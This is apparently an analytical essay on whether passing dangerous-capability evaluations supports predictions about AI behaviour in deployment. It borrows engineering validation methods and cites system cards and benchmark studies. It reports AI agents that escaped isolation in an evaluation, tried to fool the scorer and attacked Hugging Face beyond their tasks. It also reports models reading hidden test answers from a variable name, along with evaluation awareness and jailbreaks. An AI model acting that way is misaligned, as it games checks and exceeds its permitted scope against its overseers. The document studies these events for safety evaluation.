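# Can passing pre-deployment evaluations validate predictions about dangerous AI capabilities in untested deployment settings?

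## What it means for a passed evaluation to support a prediction

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as giving serious help with a biological or cyber attack. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to help decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Some tests consist of exam questions, while in others the model analyses laboratory data or tries to break into software. In uplift trials, which take more effort, people attempt a task with the model's help so that researchers can measure how much difference it makes.

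A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation by scoring low enough to stay below a danger threshold, which the developer sets at a score that would signal a worrying level of ability. The threshold is tied to a written description of the danger. Google DeepMind calls its descriptions Critical Capability Levels, which the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (2025) defines as the levels at which a model, absent safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this sort in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many of these frameworks require the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back if it reaches a specified level. A pass therefore lets the developer release the model without the next layer of protection.

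### A pass in practice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the model, provides a current example. The company distinguishes two levels of biological danger. At the High level, a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. At the Critical level, it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

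For the Critical level, OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. On three of them, it also tested a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. For those three tasks, the scores given here are from whichever version did better.

| Task | What the model predicts | Danger threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
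| SHP2 protein function | How single mutations change a human protein's activity | 0.60 (mean R²) | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 screen | Which bat coronavirus proteins let a virus enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 (composite score) | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear next as a virus of bacteria and its host evolve | 9.40 (prediction error, lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical but should keep the High safeguards in place. That conclusion is about what a skilled person with bad intentions could do with the released model, but the scores come from tasks involving proteins, harmless pseudoviruses and a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges this gap by calling the tasks proxies and the thresholds preliminary. Three of the four thresholds are based partly on a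 survey of 14 outside experts.

Passing an evaluation always means staying under a threshold that the developer chose, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses an AAV packaging test from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets the threshold at the score of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Opus 5 scored above it. In OpenAI's version, Astra passed even though its score of 0.528 was far above ESM-2's 0.288. The two models' scores should not be compared with each other, because Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and Opus 5 had none.

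A pass also applies only to the model tested. Astra stayed below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached that level in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has separate sets of biological tests for High and Critical, so the same kind of inference must be made again for each release.

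### Verification, calibration, validation and extrapolation

Engineers have long made predictions of this kind, from things they could measure to things they could not, and they have a vocabulary for judging them. An example in the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) introduces most of it. Some researchers have a 60-metre tower and twelve timed drops: six of a bowling ball, three of a basketball and three of a baseball. They want to know how long a softball would take to fall from 100 metres. That time is their quantity of interest, the quantity a decision depends on and which nobody can observe beforehand. The ball, the height and the air make up the scenario, the full set of conditions. Their model is an equation for gravity and air resistance with two uncertain numbers in it, the acceleration due to gravity and a friction coefficient. (Physicists know the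 first very precisely; the Council pretends otherwise for the sake of the example.)

Verification checks that the computer program solves the equation correctly, which is pure mathematics and requires no ball drops. Calibration uses the timed drops to narrow the uncertainty in gravity and friction. The researchers start by allowing gravity to be anything from 8 to 12 metres per second squared and friction anything from 0.2 to 2.0. The measurements, each accurate to about a tenth of a second, shrink that region to a small ellipse. Validation then checks whether the model represents reality well enough for a stated purpose. For example, someone who needs the softball's time only to within two seconds might not need any calibration.

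Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the observations. The softball prediction extrapolates in two ways, because nobody has dropped anything from above 60 metres and nobody has timed a softball. The softball's size and density fall within the range of the three tested balls, which gives the prediction some support, but its surface is different, and friction depends on smoothness and speed. A cautious engineer would limit the domain of applicability, the conditions over which the model's predictions and error bars are reliable, to the three tested balls between 10 and 60 metres, while a more liberal one would include any ball of intermediate size and density. According to the National Research Council, it was an open question in its field how much to widen the error bars outside the tested range.

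Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because anyone can soon compare them with the actual temperature. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90 percent of daily highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. For the naive method of predicting that tomorrow will be like today, the same share fell within 14°F.

For the softball, the researchers have only a model that did well on other balls. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) examines how far such evidence supports a prediction. It argues that it makes no sense to call a model valid in general, and that people can validate only a particular prediction for a particular decision. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false, strictly speaking, but engineers still get valid predictions from it wherever its errors have no significant effect on the answer.

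### Which part the AI system plays

The word "model" means different things in engineering and AI. In engineering, the model is the equation, and the falling ball is the reality it describes. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the AI model is the thing being observed, like the ball. The part that needs validating is the prediction rule, the reasoning used to turn evaluation results into a statement about deployment.

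| In model validation | With falling balls | In a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The balls | The AI system |
| The model | The equation for gravity and air resistance | The prediction rule |
| Observed quantity | Drop times from up to 60 metres | Task scores |
| Quantity of interest | The softball's time from 100 metres | What people could do with the released system |
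| Scenario variables | Ball, height, air | Tools, time and computing budgets, users |
| Verification | The program solves the equation | The test software works as its designers intended |
| Calibration | Fitting gravity and friction to the drops | Setting thresholds and adjusting scores |

Written out, the rule behind OpenAI's conclusion has roughly this form:

1. Nobody could use the system for the dangerous project unless the system had a certain skill.
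2. A system with that skill would score above the threshold.
3. This system scored below the threshold.
4. So the dangerous project is out of reach.

Only the third line comes from the evaluation. The first is OpenAI's hypothesis that creative ideation and the design of new pathogens are among the bottlenecks for experts. The second is a claim about the test and about elicitation, which is the evaluators' effort to get the best performance a model can give.

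The rule also includes any score adjustments, which can determine whether a model passes. One of OpenAI's tests for the High level has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory know-how and a threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, which would be a pass because it is below the threshold. But Astra had refused many questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90 percent, and OpenAI used that figure.

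Verification carries over fairly well. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the designers meant to conceal that exactly one candidate in each set of five would bind. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable in the test environment that had "single_true" in its name.

The analogy is loose in other respects. The biggest difference is that most evaluation suites have no explicit simulator to do the job of the equation. The researchers with the tower can compute a fall time and an error bar for any ball at any height, and a later drop can prove them wrong. OpenAI goes from four scores to "not Critical" in a single sentence and gives no probability. Oliver and colleagues insist that a prediction come with a characterised uncertainty, so by their standard this one is unfinished. Calibration is also limited, because developers set thresholds from experts'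 test scores and opinions, neither of which records what people went on to achieve with a system at a given score. Finally, unlike a ball's fall, an AI system's score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out its capabilities, and sometimes on evaluation awareness, the system's recognition that it is probably being tested.

### Why a fail counts for more than a pass

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of the same model had the opposite result. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack, though against a build that lacked some of the shipped product's protections. Twelve hours later it had adapted the attack to the official stable release. This proves that Astra can build such an attack, even if more testing shows that success is rare or expensive.

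Passing an evaluation does not by itself show that a model lacks a capability. A model can score low because it lacks the skill, or because it had too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions, and the score alone does not distinguish these. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and lists further prompting, fine-tuning and longer runs among the methods that might reveal more. Inferring from a low score that the model will lack the capability in someone else's hands requires the assumptions in the first two lines of the rule above. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

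The asymmetry between passing and failing is greatest when the test is the dangerous act itself, or close to it. Failing a proxy test, by showing the skill it measures, proves less. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because in one task Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published one that it remembered. Anthropic describes its two tests for novel biological weapons as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Opus 5 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both, and Anthropic still judged it to be below the corresponding danger level. A high proxy score therefore shows that a model has the proxy skill, but not whether it has the more dangerous capability. A low score is evidence against that capability only if the capability requires the proxy skill and the test would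 have revealed it.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. They attribute it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure. Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, for example. Benchmark scores also fail to predict behaviour in use. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Testers also cannot anticipate everything. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training. The paper adds that testing became harder in the year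 before it was written, as models more often distinguished tests from deployment and exploited loopholes in evaluations.

Most of this evidence concerns errors and safeguards, and little of it measures how far a dangerous-capability score can be from the model's actual capability. A shortcut that inflates the score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But a model that underperforms in testing can pass despite having the dangerous capability.

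On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic considers stronger, or slightly better. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind one target but not a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are thin evidence, but they did test the rule that similar scores predict similar usefulness, and the rule did badly. A passed evaluation can't test such a rule on its own, because it only provides the score on which the prediction is based. In this case the error made the new model look more dangerous than it was, but the next error could go the other way.

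In the engineering framework of Oliver and colleagues, agreement with observations is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy extrapolation. A rule that misses the observed cases by more than its stated uncertainty has already failed where it was easiest to check. But rules that agree on every observation can still disagree about unobserved cases. An equation with constant friction and one in which friction changes with speed might both fit the twelve drops but give different times for the softball. Similarly, "Astra cannot help an expert design a new pathogen" and "Astra cannot do so until someone gives it better tools" both fit the four scores that OpenAI published.

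## Stating the prediction and listing how deployment differs from the tests

Nobody can judge a prediction about deployment until it is stated exactly. The National Research Council found in 2012 that simply declaring a model "validated" is not justified. A validation statement has to name the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the domain of applicability. The Council suggests giving the accuracy as a range and a probability, for example that the true value will be 5 ± 2 with probability 0.9. Stating both lets a decision-maker judge whether they are good enough, and they usually change when people use the same model for another purpose.

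OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra is not Critical includes a quantity of interest but neither of the other two parts. A complete statement might be that a team of trained biologists spending up to $100,000 on the model over the next six months has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing a project it could not have finished without the model. These numbers are invented, but outside experts could argue about them, and readers could see which users and budgets the claim leaves out.

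Without such a statement, it is hard to say what counts as a flaw in a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cap on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a cap that stops the agent early makes the measurement wrong. If it is meant to measure the agent with exactly that cap, the measurement is fine, and the mistake comes later, when someone applies the score to users who can use more tokens.

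### Typical behaviour and maximum capability

A prediction about deployment can be about how often a model does something in ordinary use, or about the most a determined user could get it to do. A test result that is good evidence about one can be poor evidence about the other.

The rate of a behaviour is an average over everything people do with the model:

rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each w is the share of use that falls in one kind of situation, and each p is the probability of the behaviour there. Say a model gives harmful advice in 1 of 10,000 coding conversations and 1 of 100 medical ones. If 1 percent of its use is medical and the rest is coding, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000. If the medical share grows to 10 percent, the same model's overall rate rises to about 1 in 900.

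Maximum capability involves no averaging. It is the best result over all the strategies a user can afford, where a strategy is some combination of prompts, tools, money and patience:

maximum = the largest q(s) over all affordable strategies s

Here q(s) is how well strategy s works. Another option can raise the maximum but never lower it, because the user can ignore an option that doesn't help. Evaluators who try a handful of strategies therefore get a lower bound on the maximum. Software that makes a model perform worse doesn't affect the maximum, but it does affect the rate, because ordinary users may have to use it.

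Rates are easy to misread, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes for self-driving cars. Companies testing in California reported how often their automated systems disengaged and how many miles they drove, but they chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low rate could reflect easy roads. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver gave stronger evidence because it compared crashes with the distance travelled and with a benchmark for human drivers, though its conclusions apply only to similar places and conditions. Lin and colleagues want comparative claims to come with an "evaluation contract" that covers, among other things, the outcome, the exposure, the domain and the comparator, which is close to what the National Research Council asked for.

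The software around a language model can by itself change a rate greatly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on the same questions with and without different layers of this software. A DeepSeek model's share of biased answers to ambiguous questions rose from 2.7 to 28.9 percent. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by up to 37.8 percentage points, while the only significant change on a test of factual recall was an improvement. Developers can try to estimate a rate before release by simulating deployment, but this also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

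Most dangerous-capability evaluations are concerned with the best result a determined user could get from a model, because such a user might get help with a pathogen even if the average user never asks for it. The most important thing about each difference between testing and deployment is therefore how much it could improve that result.

### How near is near enough

The third part of a validation statement, the domain of applicability, requires some idea of how far a prediction can extend beyond the tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a softball, an untested ball, dropped from 100 metres, which is 40 metres above the highest test drop. The same problem arises with much smaller changes, and the Council asks whether the model's predictions would hold for a basketball that was slightly smaller, slightly less dense, or made of rubber instead of leather. At some point the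 predictions would stop being reliable, but in 2012 there was no rigorous definition of "near" that could be used to locate that point.

A model's good fit to the tested cases gives little guidance about how well it will predict untested ones. In a simpler version of the example, the model includes gravity but no air resistance, and the researchers calibrate it with the bowling ball alone. It then predicts the bowling ball's drop times quite well but gets the basketball's and the baseball's wrong, and tests with only bowling balls would not have revealed the error.

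Part of the difficulty is that distance depends on how one describes the scenario. In the standard equation for a falling ball, air resistance slows the ball at this rate:

deceleration = (3/8) × C × (air density ÷ ball density) × v² ÷ R

C is the friction coefficient, v the speed and R the radius. The equation depends on speed but not on height. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and ordinary sizes and weights, a softball dropped from 100 metres lands at about 27 metres per second, about the same speed as a baseball dropped from 60 metres. So the prediction involves a height well outside the tested range but a speed barely outside it, and anyone who trusts the equation can worry less about the extra 40 metres.

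However, the equation can't show whether the difference between leather and rubber matters. Surface texture isn't one of its variables, so it gives the same answer for a rough ball and a smooth one of the same size and weight. An engineer can vary the inputs to learn which of the listed variables matter, but only experiments or expert judgement can show whether an unlisted one does. AI evaluators have no equation, so they don't even know whether to measure distance in tokens, hours of work or something else.

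There still seems to be no general definition of "near enough". Medical device engineers have instead developed a procedure for arguing about what qualifies.

### Context of use and applicability analysis

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The developer first states the question that the model will help answer, then the model's context of use, which covers its role, its scope and the other evidence that bears on the question. The developer then rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A model that supports a diagnosis alongside scans and a doctor's examination carries less risk than the same model making the diagnosis alone. The standard requires more validation when the risk is higher.

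Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues (2021) adapted this approach to drug development in *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models*. They point out that, under this approach, some models are acceptable in some contexts but not in others, and that evaluators need to set the requirements for each application in advance.

An AI evaluation also has a context of use. If a developer will keep a safeguard whatever the score, the evaluation has little influence and a mistake in it does limited harm. OpenAI kept its High safeguards on Astra, so the tests for that level mattered less than the tests it used to decide not to treat the model as Critical. By the logic of V&V 40, a developer needs the best validation when a low score is its main reason for leaving out protection against a catastrophe.

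The standard doesn't specify how to compare the tests with the intended use. Biomedical engineers face this problem because they often can't validate a model in the setting where doctors will use it, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. In *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (2017), Pathmanathan and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration and Sandia National Laboratories found no well-established methods for assessing whether validation evidence is relevant to a proposed use, so they proposed their own. The analyst lists each difference between the validation setting and the context of use, and for each one gives a reason to trust the model despite it, drawing on evidence and subject expertise. This shows which differences still lack a good reason, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two settings are or how likely the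 model is to be right in the new one.

The ethical obstacle is at least as large in AI. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. They rated none high on external validity, the extent to which findings carry over to real deployment. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to reach that rating for the most dangerous properties. Some differences between tests and deployment will therefore always have to be addressed by argument instead of testing.

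In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software around it and C the context, including its users. A list of how deployment differs from the tests must therefore cover all three. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes questions straight to it, while the other's software makes it collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything. The two systems behave differently when asked about a drug interaction, and no test of M alone could reveal this. The paper is about whether a system acts as people want, but the same reasoning applies to what it can do.

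For a dangerous-capability suite, the list would look something like this:

| Condition | In a typical test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Inference budget | A fixed cap on tokens per attempt | Whatever the user will pay for |
| Length of task | Minutes to hours of skilled human work | Up to months |
| Scaffolding and tools | One or a few set-ups | Anything users can build or buy |
| Users | None, or recruits with limited time | Novices and experts, with as long as they like |
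| Model version | One checkpoint | Later updates, and modified copies if the weights are public |
| Number of agents | One at a time, in isolation | Many, which may share their work |

### Inference budget and task length

The inference budget, or how much computing a model may use on a task, is among the best-measured items on the list. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. They let the models summarise earlier work when it grew too long and submit answers more than once. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets in cybersecurity, hard mathematics and command-line tasks. The techniques were deliberately simple, so a determined user could probably do better.

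McFadyen and most of the others work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of token budget by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the leading models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so the budget affects how fast progress appears to be.

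Task length has its own row in the table, but the two differences are closely linked. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, and a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need around 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

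An operator needs no special skill to get this extra capability, only more tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted The Last Ones and a shorter attack on an industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

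More tokens don't always help, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success at breaking into systems rose with spending, but on a set of defensive investigations, runs that cost more did not reliably score higher. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two unnamed models gained almost nothing from budgets above 2.5 million tokens, because the extra tokens brought no progress on the harder problems. This may not hold for stronger models, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets and use them to solve harder tasks.

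A token cap may matter less for designing proteins than for hacking, because a hacking agent sees at once whether an attack worked, while a biologist may wait weeks for lab results. In an applicability analysis, this would be a reason to accept the difference between the tests and deployment, but a weak one until somebody measures the effect.

### Scaffolding and tools

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a language model into an agent. It supplies instructions and tools and feeds the results of each action back to the model. On recent coding benchmarks, the choice of scaffold has mattered surprisingly little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent, and the scaffold 0.3 percent. The scaffold made more difference to token use, with one model using twice as many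 tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three alternatives to a minimal scaffold. None of the twelve combinations raised a model's success rate, and one lowered it by 29 percentage points.

That last result doesn't lower the model's maximum score, because a determined user would have stayed with the minimal scaffold. Evaluators who also used that scaffold would have measured the maximum correctly, but those who happened to pick the worse one would have understated it by 29 points.

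Older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on a standard coding benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent, a narrower range even though it covers two models. Stronger models may need less help from their scaffolds, or there may be less room for scores to differ when they are all above 70 percent.

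Outside coding, the effects can be large. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a controlled comparison by Starace on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings across scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, with wide margins of error. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the rankings stayed stable but predictions of the models' scores got worse. Stable rankings give little assurance about a danger threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number that a model can cross without overtaking any other model.

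Tools may matter most when they supply something the model lacks. A coding agent with a command line already has nearly everything it needs, which could explain the small effects above. In *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), the agent system Biomni-A1 correctly answered nearly half of the questions that the biology system Biomni-R0 got wrong on a test of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. Because these are two different systems, the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Still, many suites use written questions like these as a first check, and a model that scored low without tools could have scored much higher with them.

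### Users

Most automated tests have no user, so their results can overstate or understate the danger in deployment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks working alone on five laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with the leading language models as well. The researchers had chosen the models for their high scores on relevant biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers. About 5 percent of the people with models completed the workflow, compared with about 7 percent of those without. This difference was well within chance, so the models gave no detectable advantage in the laboratory despite their high scores.

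The result was different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 others, who had some programming experience, doing the coding tasks, usually one each. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Testing a model alone may therefore overstate what a beginner can do with it, especially in work that requires manual skill. These results are much weaker evidence about experts, who can spot the model's mistakes and already have the manual skill. Both trials also used models that are now old, so beginners may have less difficulty with current ones.

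User skill matters least when the agent does everything itself. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans at offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion in their title. They also mention a difference that isn't in the table. Realistic tests probably need active defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such defenders are expensive to include, and the results would depend on how good they are. Without them, a test makes the model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded target. If the model fails to complete the attack even with nobody defending, this particular difference makes its pass on the evaluation more convincing.

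### Fine-tuning and updates

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can train it further. Users can undo its safety training or optimise it for a harmful purpose, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI faced this difference when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and handled it much as one would in an applicability analysis. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), testing should include a reasonable range of the modifications that malicious people could feasibly make, so the company modified the model itself as part of its testing.

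*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that malicious fine-tuning made gpt-oss more capable, especially in biology, but the model still scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, on average. OpenAI concluded that even its own training software, which it considers among the best in the field, had not brought the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. This is stronger evidence than a low score on the original model, because few attackers could have trained it better. But published weights stay available while training methods improve, so the conclusion could be relied on only for a limited time.

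Company updates also change a model behind the company's own interface. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions, or checkpoints, of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The later one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability do not always need a new release. To justify ignoring this difference, the company would have to make a commitment, such as to repeat the tests after every update.

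### Many agents acting together

Suites usually score one agent at a time. If agents really do work in isolation, it is simple to predict what a large number of them will achieve. When each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and 1,200 agents, this comes to about 70 percent. With p = 0, it is zero for any number of agents. The formula fails if the agents can exchange information, because one agent can then continue from where another stopped.

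In July 2026 this happened inside an evaluation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two people from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

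Many of the agents had received tasks that a defect in the benchmark made impossible. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts because the results would help the others. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For those milestones p may have been close to zero, in which case the formula would have predicted that nothing would happen.

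The incident is also evidence about how often a behaviour occurs. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A test in which each agent works alone could not have measured that rate.

However, this is the weakest measurement on the list. There was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same tasks and budgets, so nobody knows how much communication added. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The incident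 does establish that isolation was an assumption of the test and that this assumption was false.

### When several differences act at once

An applicability analysis considers the differences one at a time, but in deployment they occur together. Suppose an attack needs both a large token budget and a specialised tool. The attack fails in a test that adds only the budget and in a test that adds only the tool. An analyst could therefore honestly justify treating each difference as harmless, yet a user with both the budget and the tool would succeed.

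Some evidence suggests that effects do combine in this way. Extra tokens did little for some of the weaker models and a lot for newer ones, so the effect of budget depends on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the effect of scaffolds does too. They compared three leading models under four set-ups, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. That set-up raised one model's score for such help to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A correction that evaluators worked out on last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's. Testing the conditions in combination would be safest, but six conditions with only two settings each already require 64 combinations.

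## Estimating the gap between model and reality from data

A list of the differences between tests and deployment doesn't show how much those differences would change the result. Statisticians who work with computer simulations have a similar problem, and many treat the gap between simulation and reality as an unknown to estimate from data. This works well within the range of the observations, but outside that range its accuracy depends on what people already know about the gap.

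### Adding the gap to the equation

After calibrating a simulation, people often made predictions as if the fitted parameter values were exact. In 2001 Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that keeps track of the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and also tries to correct the simulation's own faults. One of their examples was a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk, in Russia. In its simplest form, their equation for an observation is

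z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

- z is the observation.
- x stands for the conditions that experimenters can set or measure.
- η(x, θ) is the simulation's output under those conditions.
- θ stands for the parameters, whose values nobody knows exactly.
- δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference from reality that remains even at the best parameter values.
- ε is measurement noise.

Repeating a measurement many times averages out the noise but leaves the discrepancy exactly as it was.

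The "best" value for a parameter can mean two things. Some parameters are tuning factors with no meaning outside the program, and their best value is the one that best fits the data. Others are physical quantities with a true value, which may differ from the best-fitting one because a wrong value can partly compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model.

Nobody has a formula for δ, or they would have put it in the model. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore give it a prior, a probability distribution that describes which curves are plausible before anyone looks at the data. They use a Gaussian process, under which the values of δ at any set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. In the version that Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model*, analyse, δ has a mean of zero everywhere and a typical size τ, and the correlation between its values at two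 points depends on how far apart they are. A common choice is

correlation = exp(−(x − x′)² ÷ ρ²)

where ρ sets how quickly the correlation fades. This prior says that the simulation is as likely to be too high as too low, and that its error changes smoothly.

Suppose that ρ is 1 and that experimenters know δ exactly at one point. At a distance of 0.1 the correlation is 0.99, so the best estimate of δ there is 99 percent of the known value, and the uncertainty falls to 14 percent of τ. At a distance of 2 the correlation is 0.02, so the best estimate is almost zero and the uncertainty is almost τ, about what it was before the measurement.

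Bayes' rule then gives a joint distribution for the parameters and the discrepancy:

p(θ, δ | z) ∝ p(z | θ, δ) × p(δ) × p(θ)

A pair of θ and δ has a high probability if together they come close to the observations and if each was plausible beforehand. Tuo and Wu show that, with a flat prior on θ, the most probable pair is the one that minimises

sum of squared misfits + (σ² ÷ τ²) × (size and roughness of δ)

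where σ² is the variance of the noise. The method therefore chooses the parameters that leave the smallest and smoothest discrepancy. If the real discrepancy is large, this preference leads to the wrong parameters.

### A machine with friction

O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains the difficulty with a "simple machine" from a paper he wrote with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir, *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). Someone puts an amount of effort x into the machine and gets an amount of work out. The model is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction:

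work = 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x)

Friction takes about 5 percent of the ideal output at x = 1, 17 percent at x = 4 and 23 percent at x = 6.

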